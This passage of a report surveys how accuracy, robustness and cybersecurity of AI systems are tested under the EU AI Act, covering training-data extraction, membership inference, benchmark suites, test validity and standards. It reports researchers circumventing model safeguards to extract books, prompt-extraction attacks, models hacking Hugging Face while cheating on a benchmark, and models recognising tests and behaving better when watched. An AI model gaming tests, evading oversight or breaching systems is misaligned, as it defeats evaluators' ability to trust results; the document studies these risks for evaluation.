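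Commercial products can leak long texts too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
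| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models. They used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and still recovered 10% or less in most experiments. The results show that safeguards in commercial products can fail to prevent extraction, but they provide little evidence about whether a private document that appeared once in the training data could be extracted.

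### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive, for example if a model was trained only on the files of psychiatric patients. Most tests rely on a model's tendency to predict text it has seen before slightly better than new text. They give each record a score, and the usual summary is again the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means no better than chance.

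Testers also report what share of training records a test identifies when it wrongly flags only a small share of other records, such as 1%. This matters when training records are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 CVs were in the training data, a test that identifies 10% of training records at that error rate will flag 100 CVs correctly and 990 wrongly.

Many published successes in identifying training data resulted from errors in test design. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from after 2022 as records the model had not been trained on. A test can separate these by subject and vocabulary, without any information from the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that had no access to the model. It recognised 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better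 than the best real test on that benchmark.

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using models whose developers had published the training data, its order and snapshots saved during training. They compared text that a snapshot had already been trained on with text that came later in the same shuffled data. On their main set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published tests distinguished the two groups of text significantly better than chance.

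Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results with 18 tests and models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests averaged 0.68, but much of that score came from curated maths problems, which were far easier to recognise than other data. On data from the first stage of training, the best simple test averaged only 0.59. When the researchers deliberately made the comparison texts differ from the training texts, scores changed by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

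Stronger methods exist, but they take a lot of computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models, some with a given record and some without, to measure how much difference the record makes. The score still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training a small model on half as much data, but passing over it twice, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between membership scores and extraction, so a good result on one test doesn't remove the need for the other.

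A provider that does its own fine-tuning can get a much more reliable result by removing duplicates, setting aside a random part of the records before training, and later checking whether a test can tell these records from the ones used for training. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the model.

### Which tests an outsider can run

An outside evaluator's access determines which of these questions she can answer:

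| Test | With ordinary access to the product | With more access |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden triggers | She can try suspected triggers, but finding none shows little | Weights allow scans, and training data allow a search for the poison |
| Retrieval poisoning | She can spot false answers, but may not find their source | A test copy of the database lets her plant a document and measure both rates |
| Extraction | She can show that a text she already has comes out | Token probabilities show how likely a leak is, and training data show what share of the data is at risk |
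| Membership inference | Most methods don't work without token probabilities | Training data show whether the test is valid, and the strongest method also requires training many similar models |

Evaluators can also learn more about what a model has memorized by fine-tuning it than by using ordinary prompts. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning had weakened its safeguards. An evaluator who could only use the chat interface might have concluded that the articles could not be extracted.

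### What "model flaws" could mean

The last item on the Act's list, "model flaws", has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the other items on the list exploit models that work as designed. For example, a model that learns from poisoned data is doing what its developers built it to do. Nolte and colleagues therefore propose reading "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

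This reading fits the article's purpose, because it keeps ordinary mistakes out of the cybersecurity rules. But the definition is nearly circular, since a vulnerability is already a weakness that someone can exploit. It also gives testers nothing separate to measure, because every successful jailbreak, extraction or backdoor would reveal a model flaw. The term is not needed to cover new attacks either, because the list is already open-ended.

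The term can still be useful if it covers weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Suppose a tester finds that the benefits chatbot has memorised a claimant's home address. The provider has no attack to detect or respond to, but it can "resolve" the flaw, to use the article's word, by retraining the model or filtering its output. If the chatbot merely gives a claimant the wrong address for the benefits office, that is an accuracy problem.

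## What current benchmark suites cover and what they miss

Each test described so far examines one property of a model or product. To check a model against the whole AI Act, a tester needs many such tests and has to decide which test corresponds to which legal phrase. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI made the best-known attempt in October 2024 with COMPL-AI, a benchmark suite (a set of benchmarks meant to be run together). A European Commission spokesperson welcomed it as "a first step", according to Business Wire. Its makers stress that it is not an official compliance checker.

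### From a legal phrase to a score

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) built the suite in *COMPL-AI Framework* from the principles in Recital 27, which come from the 2019 guidelines. For each principle, they collected the relevant articles of the Act, translated them into technical requirements for language models, and looked for public benchmarks to measure those requirements.

Article 15(4), for example, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Guldimann and colleagues combined this phrase with the duty to evaluate models in Article 55 and called the result "Robustness and Predictability". They measured it with five benchmarks:

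- **Altered MMLU.** MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers changed 500 of them in ten ways, such as adding typing errors, filler words or dialect. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, capped at 1.
- **BoolQ contrast set.** The model sees a text, a yes-or-no question and the correct answer. It then has to answer a slightly different question, to which the correct answer is the opposite.
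- **IMDB contrast set.** This works in a similar way, but a small change to a text turns a positive opinion into a negative one, or the reverse.
- **Forecasts.** The model predicts a quantity that can only rise, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, for five future dates. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the dates.
- **Self-consistency.** The model describes a topic, then rewrites each sentence from the bare facts in it. ChatGPT checks whether the two versions contradict each other.

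The score for the requirement is the average of the five. These are the results for four of the twelve models tested:

| Model | Altered MMLU | BoolQ | IMDB | Forecasts | Self-consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | not run | not run | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
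| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Developers replaced all of these models long ago, so the scores are only of historical interest. How the models got those scores still matters, because the current version of the suite uses nearly the same robustness tests.

Only the altered MMLU questions test robustness in the Act's sense, which is that performance holds up under changes that shouldn't affect it. All eleven models tested on these questions scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Mistral-7B kept 98% of its accuracy but still came last on the requirement as a whole, mainly because of the two contrast sets, which measure whether a model responds to a change that does matter. That is closer to reading comprehension.

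In the BoolQ test, the right answer is always the opposite of the one the model has just seen, so a program that simply reversed that answer would get a perfect score. Four models scored 0.35 or less, worse than random guessing, probably because they tended to repeat the answer they had been given. On the forecast test, a model whose forecasts are unrelated to the dates scores about 0.5, so Mistral-7B's 0.58 is barely better than chance.

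Missing results can also distort the average. On the two robustness tests with results for both models, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.825 and Claude 3 Opus 0.815. Their overall robustness averages are much further apart, at 0.90 and 0.81.

Guldimann and colleagues quote the sentence in Article 15 about technical redundancy, but their benchmark suite doesn't test for it. They tested models without the software that normally surrounds them, so the suite can't show whether a product can handle a broken database or has a working fallback plan.

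### Attacks and other hard cases

Two benchmarks test "Cyberattack Resilience", the technical requirement for Article 15(5), on attacks. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a secret password or grant access without it. The game produced 126,000 attacks, and the score is the share that fail. LLM RuLES measures how often a model follows the rules it is given in 14 scenarios, such as keeping a secret or refereeing rock-paper-scissors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.80, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 0.77. Mistral-7B had the lowest, 0.27.

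Both benchmarks use fixed inputs, so they don't show how a model would fare against an adaptive attacker. The TensorTrust attacks also arrive as user messages, so an agent that resists them may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead calculates what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models.

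COMPL-AI tests harmful requests under another principle, societal well-being, and every model scored at least 0.98. Guldimann and colleagues credit the models' safety training. The scoring method could also explain the results, because a program checked the answers for toxic language, which polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon would not contain.

Guldimann and colleagues report that they found no agreed technical definition of corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results) and no adequate tool for testing whether a model's explanations are true. They could not examine training data because developers had not released it. For interpretability, they used calibration as a substitute, which covers only part of the idea.

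Two other existing benchmarks were uninformative. The privacy test asks a model to complete sentences of the form "The email address of [name] is", and every model got a perfect score. The copyright test checks whether a model continues passages from well-known books, and no model scored below 0.98. Guldimann and colleagues attribute these results to weak tests, since they had to guess which texts were in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted long passages from commercial products, which supports this view.

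### What has changed since 2024

*COMPL-AI*, the software page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a renewed suite of 27 tests that is still being updated. Nine tests measure general capabilities, and several of those are much harder than their predecessors. Robustness still has five tests, but MMLU-Pro, a harder question set, has replaced MMLU. Resistance to attack still has two tests. Support for the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice is planned.

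The renewed suite also scores some multiple-choice tests differently. The first version often treated the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, which Hua and colleagues found could exaggerate the model's sensitivity to wording. The new version scores the model's written answer. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI warn that old and new scores are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same benchmark.

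Test results have appeared more slowly than new tests. In September 2025, the newest result files behind the public leaderboard, LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board*, were about nine months old. INSAIT separately reported that two small models, which DeepSeek had made by further training models from Meta and Alibaba, scored lowest on cybersecurity of all the models tested. They were also easier to hijack than the models they were based on, but they produced less toxic text. Further training can improve one property and damage another, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model should repeat the security tests.

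A bank's experience shows what can happen when an organisation turns such a suite into a routine. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard that BNP Paribas uses to help staff who are not engineers review language models. It follows COMPL-AI's 18 technical requirements, of which benchmarks can measure 12. The researchers tried it on four small open models and combined four of the scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100:

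| | Weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | 35% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity | 25% | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust Factor | | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |

The proper robustness test needs token probabilities, which the bank's set-up did not provide, so the dashboard ran a simpler check that gave every model a perfect score. Those scores don't show that the models were robust. The privacy scores are also identical, because the tool scanned a set of invented bank documents instead of testing the models. Together, the robustness and privacy scores contribute 34.6 points to every model's Trust Factor, more than half of the total.

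Quériaux and colleagues report both facts, and the dashboard marks the robustness score as coming from a substitute check. But the mark doesn't appear on the overall gauge, which may be all a busy manager looks at. In a small trial with ten staff, most of them AI researchers, people answered 70% of questions about a set of results correctly with the dashboard and 45% with the raw files. But only three of the ten could work out from the dashboard how many benchmarks had been run, while seven could do so from the raw files. That difference could be due to chance, but a reviewer needs to know how many benchmarks were run to judge how much a score covers.

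### Comparing benchmarks with the Code's lists

COMPL-AI starts from the law and looks for tests, whereas *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing benchmarks and examines which of the Code of Practice's concerns their questions address. The Code lists capabilities (things a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack) and propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts) that may contribute to systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* uses 13 capabilities and nine propensities.

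One study reviewed the documents of five large developers to identify commonly used benchmarks. It selected five, including MMLU and the social bias test BBQ, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. It left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total.

Nobody could label that many questions by hand, so a language model did it. The researchers first labelled a sample of 597 questions themselves and compared three models with their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and it then labelled the full set. A question could get several labels. Some of the results were:

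| Item on the Code's lists | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |

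The last column averages the shares within the six benchmarks, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. When all the questions are pooled, hallucination accounts for 54% of them. Another table in the paper gives slightly different counts, such as 106,680 for hallucination. Self-replication, automated AI research, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems also got no questions.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence that the Code requires. That conclusion is sound, but it concerns six general benchmarks. Developers usually test for cyberattack and weapons risks separately, so the conclusion doesn't show that they neglect those risks. The researchers' survey lists SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the six benchmarks don't include it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous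 Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' practices with the Code, also records company evaluations for both cyberattacks and weapons.

### Does counting questions measure coverage?

The large numbers in the table are much less reliable evidence than the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. A multiple-choice exam normally doesn't let the model decline to answer, so it can't be used to measure how often the model hallucinates.

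The reliability figure is even more misleading. The 36,258 questions include difficult puzzles and exam questions from different subjects. Yet Prandi and colleagues found that none of the six benchmarks systematically tests whether a model gives the same answer the next day or copes with small changes in the input, which the 2019 guidelines call reproducibility and reliability respectively. Testing either property depends on how the tester uses a question. For example, any question can test reproducibility, but only if the tester asks it repeatedly.

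Adding up labels can also overstate coverage. Prandi and colleagues estimate that 88% of the questions bear on the risk of harmful manipulation, but this counts every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, are labelled as being about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

Even the total is inflated, because it counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, of which only 14,042 are test questions. Nearly all the rest are practice questions that come with the download and that testers don't use to score models.

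Some labels are doubtful as well. The classifier labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as testing hallucination. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam addresses future risks. More likely, the classifier attached a standard set of labels to most of the exam's questions, since it is hard to see how an ordinary exam question could reveal harmful intentions. The check against human labels was unlikely to catch this, because only 30 of the 597 sample questions came from that exam.

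A classifier can also miss a rare category, and a sample of 597 questions is too small to show how often it does. Still, the zero for evading human oversight is easy to believe, because a tester can't find out whether a model would hide its actions just by asking it. The tester has to give the model a task and someone to hide its actions from. A few well-designed scenarios like this would add more coverage than another 100,000 exam questions.

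### Internal and external validity

Better coverage would not be enough if the tests themselves were poor. The Code therefore asks providers for internal and external validity as well as reproducibility. Its examples of how to show internal validity (that a result is correct for the test itself) include:

- using large enough samples and checking statistical significance
- ruling out other explanations for a result
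- keeping test questions out of the training data
- repeating the test under different conditions
- reading what the model actually did.

To show that a test result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere (external validity), a provider can document the test environment and how it differs from real use.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

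*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the Commission's research centre, reviewed about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks and reached a similar verdict. According to a summary, *AI Benchmarks*, the problems include biased datasets, poor documentation, contamination, and a failure to tell real differences from noise. All of these weaken internal validity. The review also found that most testing relies on text, takes place on a single occasion, and neglects how people interact with a system over time. This weakens external validity, particularly for agents and for products that change after release.

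*AI Benchmarks* also mentions construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The Code does not list this as a separate requirement, but a test with large samples, careful statistics and realistic questions can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a "robustness" score might mostly reflect reading comprehension.

Prandi and colleagues cite research that found many safety benchmarks really measure general ability, and COMPL-AI's results fit this pattern. Across the twelve models, capability scores have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with both robustness scores and scores for resistance to attack. Guldimann and colleagues emphasise the exceptions, such as Mixtral-8x7B, which ranks sixth for capability but eleventh for resistance to attack. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because more capable models may really be more robust.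 But a provider can't treat a higher robustness score as proof that it has improved robustness specifically, rather than general capability.

Reading the record of what a model did also matters more as models get better at finding shortcuts, because a score obtained by cheating is not internally valid, however many tasks the test contains. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

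### When a model recognises a test

External validity also depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. This has become harder to assume because models increasingly show signs of detecting that they are being tested, including remarks about it in some models' written reasoning.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were shown 1,000 prompts and transcripts, and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's area under the ROC curve was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Human judges did better, at 0.92. Much more capable models have appeared since.

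Recognising a test is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. If it does, the measured rate of bad behaviour is a mixture:

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Here *a* is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, $r_1$ is how often it misbehaves in those cases, and $r_0$ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of the cases it recognises and in 10% of the rest. If it recognises 20% of the test cases, the measured rate is 8.2%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The provider would report that harmful actions had fallen by two thirds, but users would still face a rate of about 10% because their tasks are not tests.

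Removing the cases in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Testers can learn more by running each scenario in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one and comparing the results. A large difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on how real the situation looks, but a small one could also mean that the model recognised both versions as tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code calls for signatories to use methods that minimise deception by the model during evaluation, but it doesn't specify how a provider could tell whether those methods had worked.

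Test awareness is a bigger problem for the dangerous-behaviour tests under Article 55 than for the accuracy tests under Article 15. A CV-screening tool receives applications one at a time, and a tester can submit realistic ones through the form applicants use, so the model has few signs that it is being tested. It is much harder to make a believable scenario in which an agent happens to find the password to a power station. Accuracy is also harder to fake, because detecting a test doesn't give a model more facts, though the model can make more effort or deliberately do worse.

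### The criterion and current tests compared

The fallback plan is the least tested of the five parts in the table below. Neither COMPL-AI nor any of the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP tests it, even though an evaluator could run a basic test simply by switching off a component, such as the benefits chatbot's income database, and checking whether the system passes the case to a person.

| Part of the criterion | What the EU texts ask | What testers usually test | What is usually missing |
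|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15: an "appropriate level" for the intended purpose, with the metric and result in the instructions for use | Exam questions, coding and mathematics, with one correct answer each | The customer's own tasks, long answers, separate counts of wrong and declined answers, results for different groups of people |
| Reliability | Article 15: "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Typing errors and rewording in short questions | Long conversations, failing tools, feedback loops, tests of the whole product |
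| Reproducibility | 2019 guidelines: the same behaviour under the same conditions. Article 15: systems "perform consistently". Code: consistent evaluation results | Often a single run of each test | Repeated runs, published variation between runs, saved outputs |
| Resilience to attack | Article 15: measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Article 55: adversarial testing | Fixed lists of known attacks, with red teaming at some large developers | Adaptive attacks, results for several numbers of attempts, poisoned data, detection and response |
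| Fallback plan | 2019 guidelines: a safeguard for when the system fails. Article 15: backup plans as one possible means to robustness | Almost nothing in public suites | Deliberate failures of components, and checks that a person or a simpler system takes over in time |

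## How the required level is set for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, no limit on how far performance may drop when users make typing errors, and no maximum attack success rate. Better tests cannot supply these limits, because they only measure how often a product fails. Until a European standard provides more exact requirements, the provider of a high-risk system has to work out the required level from general legal terms and be ready to defend it.

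### "Appropriate" or "as resilient as possible"

Article 15 words the duty differently in three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attackers, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

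The first two wordings seem to conflict. An appropriate level could be one that is good enough, while "as resilient as possible" suggests that a provider must keep improving as long as it can. Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general rule and paragraph 4 as what that rule means for robustness. On that reading, if a benefits chatbot handles misspelled questions tolerably but its provider could easily improve it, the provider must do so.

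They think the required level is slightly lower for cybersecurity, because providers largely control errors and faults within their systems but can't control attackers. This reasoning suits a company that builds its whole product, but it is less convincing for one that rents a language model, which also has little control over how the model responds to a typing error.

Paragraph 1 also requires systems to "perform consistently", again without a number. If this means low variance over time, as Nolte and colleagues suggest, someone still has to decide how low the variance must be. Suppose a provider declares 80% accuracy and repeats the same test every month, and chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of one percentage point. Requiring scores to stay within one point of 80% would fail an unchanged system about one month in three. A three-point limit would almost never fail that system,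 but one whose true accuracy had fallen to 78% would still pass in about five months out of six.

### Purpose, risk and the state of the art

Articles 8 and 9 are meant to set the required level. Under Article 8, it depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, find an "appropriate balance" between the measures it takes, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Nolte and colleagues conclude that "as resilient as possible" allows the provider to weigh robustness against the Act's other requirements.

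An invented example shows what weighing can involve. The benefits chatbot gives a wrong verdict on eligibility for 2% of correctly spelled questions and 5% of misspelled ones. A spelling corrector would cut the second figure to 3% but raise the first to 2.5%, because it sometimes "corrects" the name of an unfamiliar benefit. If a share *s* of all questions is misspelled, the corrector reduces the total number of wrong verdicts only when

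$$2s > 0.5\,(1-s), \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > 20\%.$$

Below 20%, the corrector makes the chatbot more robust but less accurate overall. The provider might still be right to install it if most of the people who misspell their questions are writing in a second language. Without the corrector, the errors would mainly affect them, and the Act covers risks to fundamental rights.

The required level also depends on the state of the art, which means comparing the system with other products. Tamponi and colleagues describe the state of the art as widely accepted good practice at a given time, so a provider doesn't have to match the most secure model on the market. But in the July 2026 prompt-injection results, the weakest model let through about twenty times as many attacks as the strongest. A provider that chose the weakest model for a CV-screening tool would need a good reason, such as strict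 limits on what the tool can do.

The two comparisons can also give conflicting results. If every available model gives dangerous advice too often, a product can match the state of the art and still carry an unacceptable risk. Its provider would then have to narrow the product's purpose, for example by letting the chatbot explain the rules but leaving verdicts to a caseworker. Because risk management is continuous, a level that was appropriate in 2027 may be too low in 2029 even if the product hasn't changed.

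Even with all of this, two careful providers could arrive at different numbers. For most of the sensitive areas the Act lists, including employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so outsiders might not question the level it chose until the product is on sale.

### From components to the whole system

The required level applies to the whole system, but much of the evidence concerns its parts. Nolte and colleagues interpret the requirement component by component because Article 15(5) mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. They would then combine the results.

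Aggregation works only if the provider knows how the failures overlap. Suppose a CV-screening tool has two defences against hidden instructions. The model obeys 10% of them, and a separate filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, an instruction gets past both defences 1% of the time. If the same instructions defeat both, the figure is 10%. In general, when two defences fail with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that both fail lies anywhere in the range

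$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

Testing the model and the filter separately gives the same results in either case, so only testing them together can show which figure is right. Attackers will also look for the overlap, which moves the true figure towards the upper end. Ordinary errors can overlap too, for example when a misspelling causes errors in both the chatbot's search and its model.

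Component tests are still useful for finding the cause of a failure and for deciding what to retest when a supplier changes its model.

### What a harmonised standard changes

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests them, and two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through their joint committee, JTC 21. The request covers ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects.

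Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it is then up to the authorities to prove that the product does not comply. Following the standard is voluntary, and the presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard links to its clauses.

Before citing a standard, the European Commission checks it against criteria that it described in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements must concern the product, not the company's competence. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

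Requiring reproducible tests is difficult for security, because skilled testers who adapt their attacks reveal more than a fixed list of attacks does, but their work is harder to repeat. A standard could address this by prescribing test conditions, such as the testers' access, hours and knowledge of the defences, and requiring a full record of what they tried.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

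Providers of high-risk systems can already rely on one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard supporting the Act and notes that the presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The provider of a CV-screening tool can therefore rely on the standard for a presumption that its procedure for testing each new version is lawful, but not that the tool is accurate enough.

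| Subject | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft or publication date listed |
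| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft or publication date listed |

The letters "pr" mark a draft, and an enquiry is the stage at which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on it.

The standards for accuracy and robustness have fallen furthest behind. In 2025, the German standards body listed a single document for both, prEN 18229-2 (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*). That number now refers to a standard on transparency. DIN still shows the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes the transparency standard, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has changed the title to match. Accuracy and robustness have moved to two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4 and Part 5. Older guides that recommend prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness therefore point to the wrong standard.

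CEN and CENELEC had hoped to finish the standards by the end of 2026. In October 2025 they assigned a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided that a standard could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). In that case, comments from the enquiry would not be addressed until the next version.

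Even with this shortcut, the timetable is tight. The quality management standard took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the drafts on accuracy and robustness would have to go out for enquiry around the end of 2026 to be cited before Article 15 starts to apply in December 2027. If they are late, Article 15 still applies, and providers have to show compliance without a presumption of conformity.

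The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, which are rules it adopts itself when standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so then but might issue guidance. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules on using common specifications, as part of a reform meant to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026)).

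### What the cybersecurity draft contains

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* is the most useful of these documents for testing generative models, although it may still change. Under it, the provider first describes the system's circumstances, weaknesses and threats, and decides which risks matter. For each kind of attack named in Article 15(5), the draft then lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. A chapter on testing covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red teaming, and includes a clause on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

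Its definitions settle several questions that the Act leaves open:

- Prompt injection is an attack in its own right. The direct kind arrives in the user's own input, and the indirect kind in material such as a web page. The direct kind includes any crafted instruction meant to make a system act against its intended use, which covers most jailbreaks.
- Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so a false document in a benefits chatbot's database would count.
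- A model flaw is a weakness in the model's design, configuration or implementation. A note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks, although the definition itself refers to a weakness "that is exploited".

The draft's definition of an adversarial example still comes from work on classifiers, since it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input. The draft also keeps the Act's focus on malicious third parties, so it remains unclear whether an employee who jailbreaks her employer's system is covered.

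The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but it is unlikely to set many numerical limits. The clause on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as four other headings, so there is little room for separate limits for each attack and product type. The clause on threats to generative models is about a page long, while the attacks on the Act's list take up more than ten. Providers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify this in their documentation. That flexibility is sensible when defences change quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand that choices not be arbitrary.

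### What providers can use in the meantime

For robustness, the most practical official text is Guide 10 from the Spanish agency AESIA (2025), a non-binding companion to its guide on accuracy. It breaks robustness into properties that a provider can test separately. Stability and sensitivity concern how much the output may change when the input changes. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output and whether they should. Reachability applies to agents and concerns whether a system reaches the states it should and avoids the ones it should not. This property suits agents based on language models well, because testers judge what the agent did rather than how it phrased its report.

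The guide reuses the accuracy guide's example of detecting false complaints. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each with words from a general Spanish list, and checks whether the verdict changes. The example specifies the share of words to replace but sets no limit on how many verdicts may change.

Random word replacement is also a crude test for a language model. Suppose the meaning of a 200-word complaint depends on four words, such as "not" or "stolen". Replacing ten words at random will hit at least one of the four about 19% of the time. If that changes the correct verdict, the test will count a sensible response as a failure. Real spelling mistakes or human-checked paraphrases would be a fairer test.

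AESIA also puts more emphasis on fallback plans than the benchmark suites do. It stresses that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way when its robustness can't be guaranteed, and it devotes a separate section to redundancy and backup plans.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It requires security testing before release but sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

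The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks, the type of program that includes language models:

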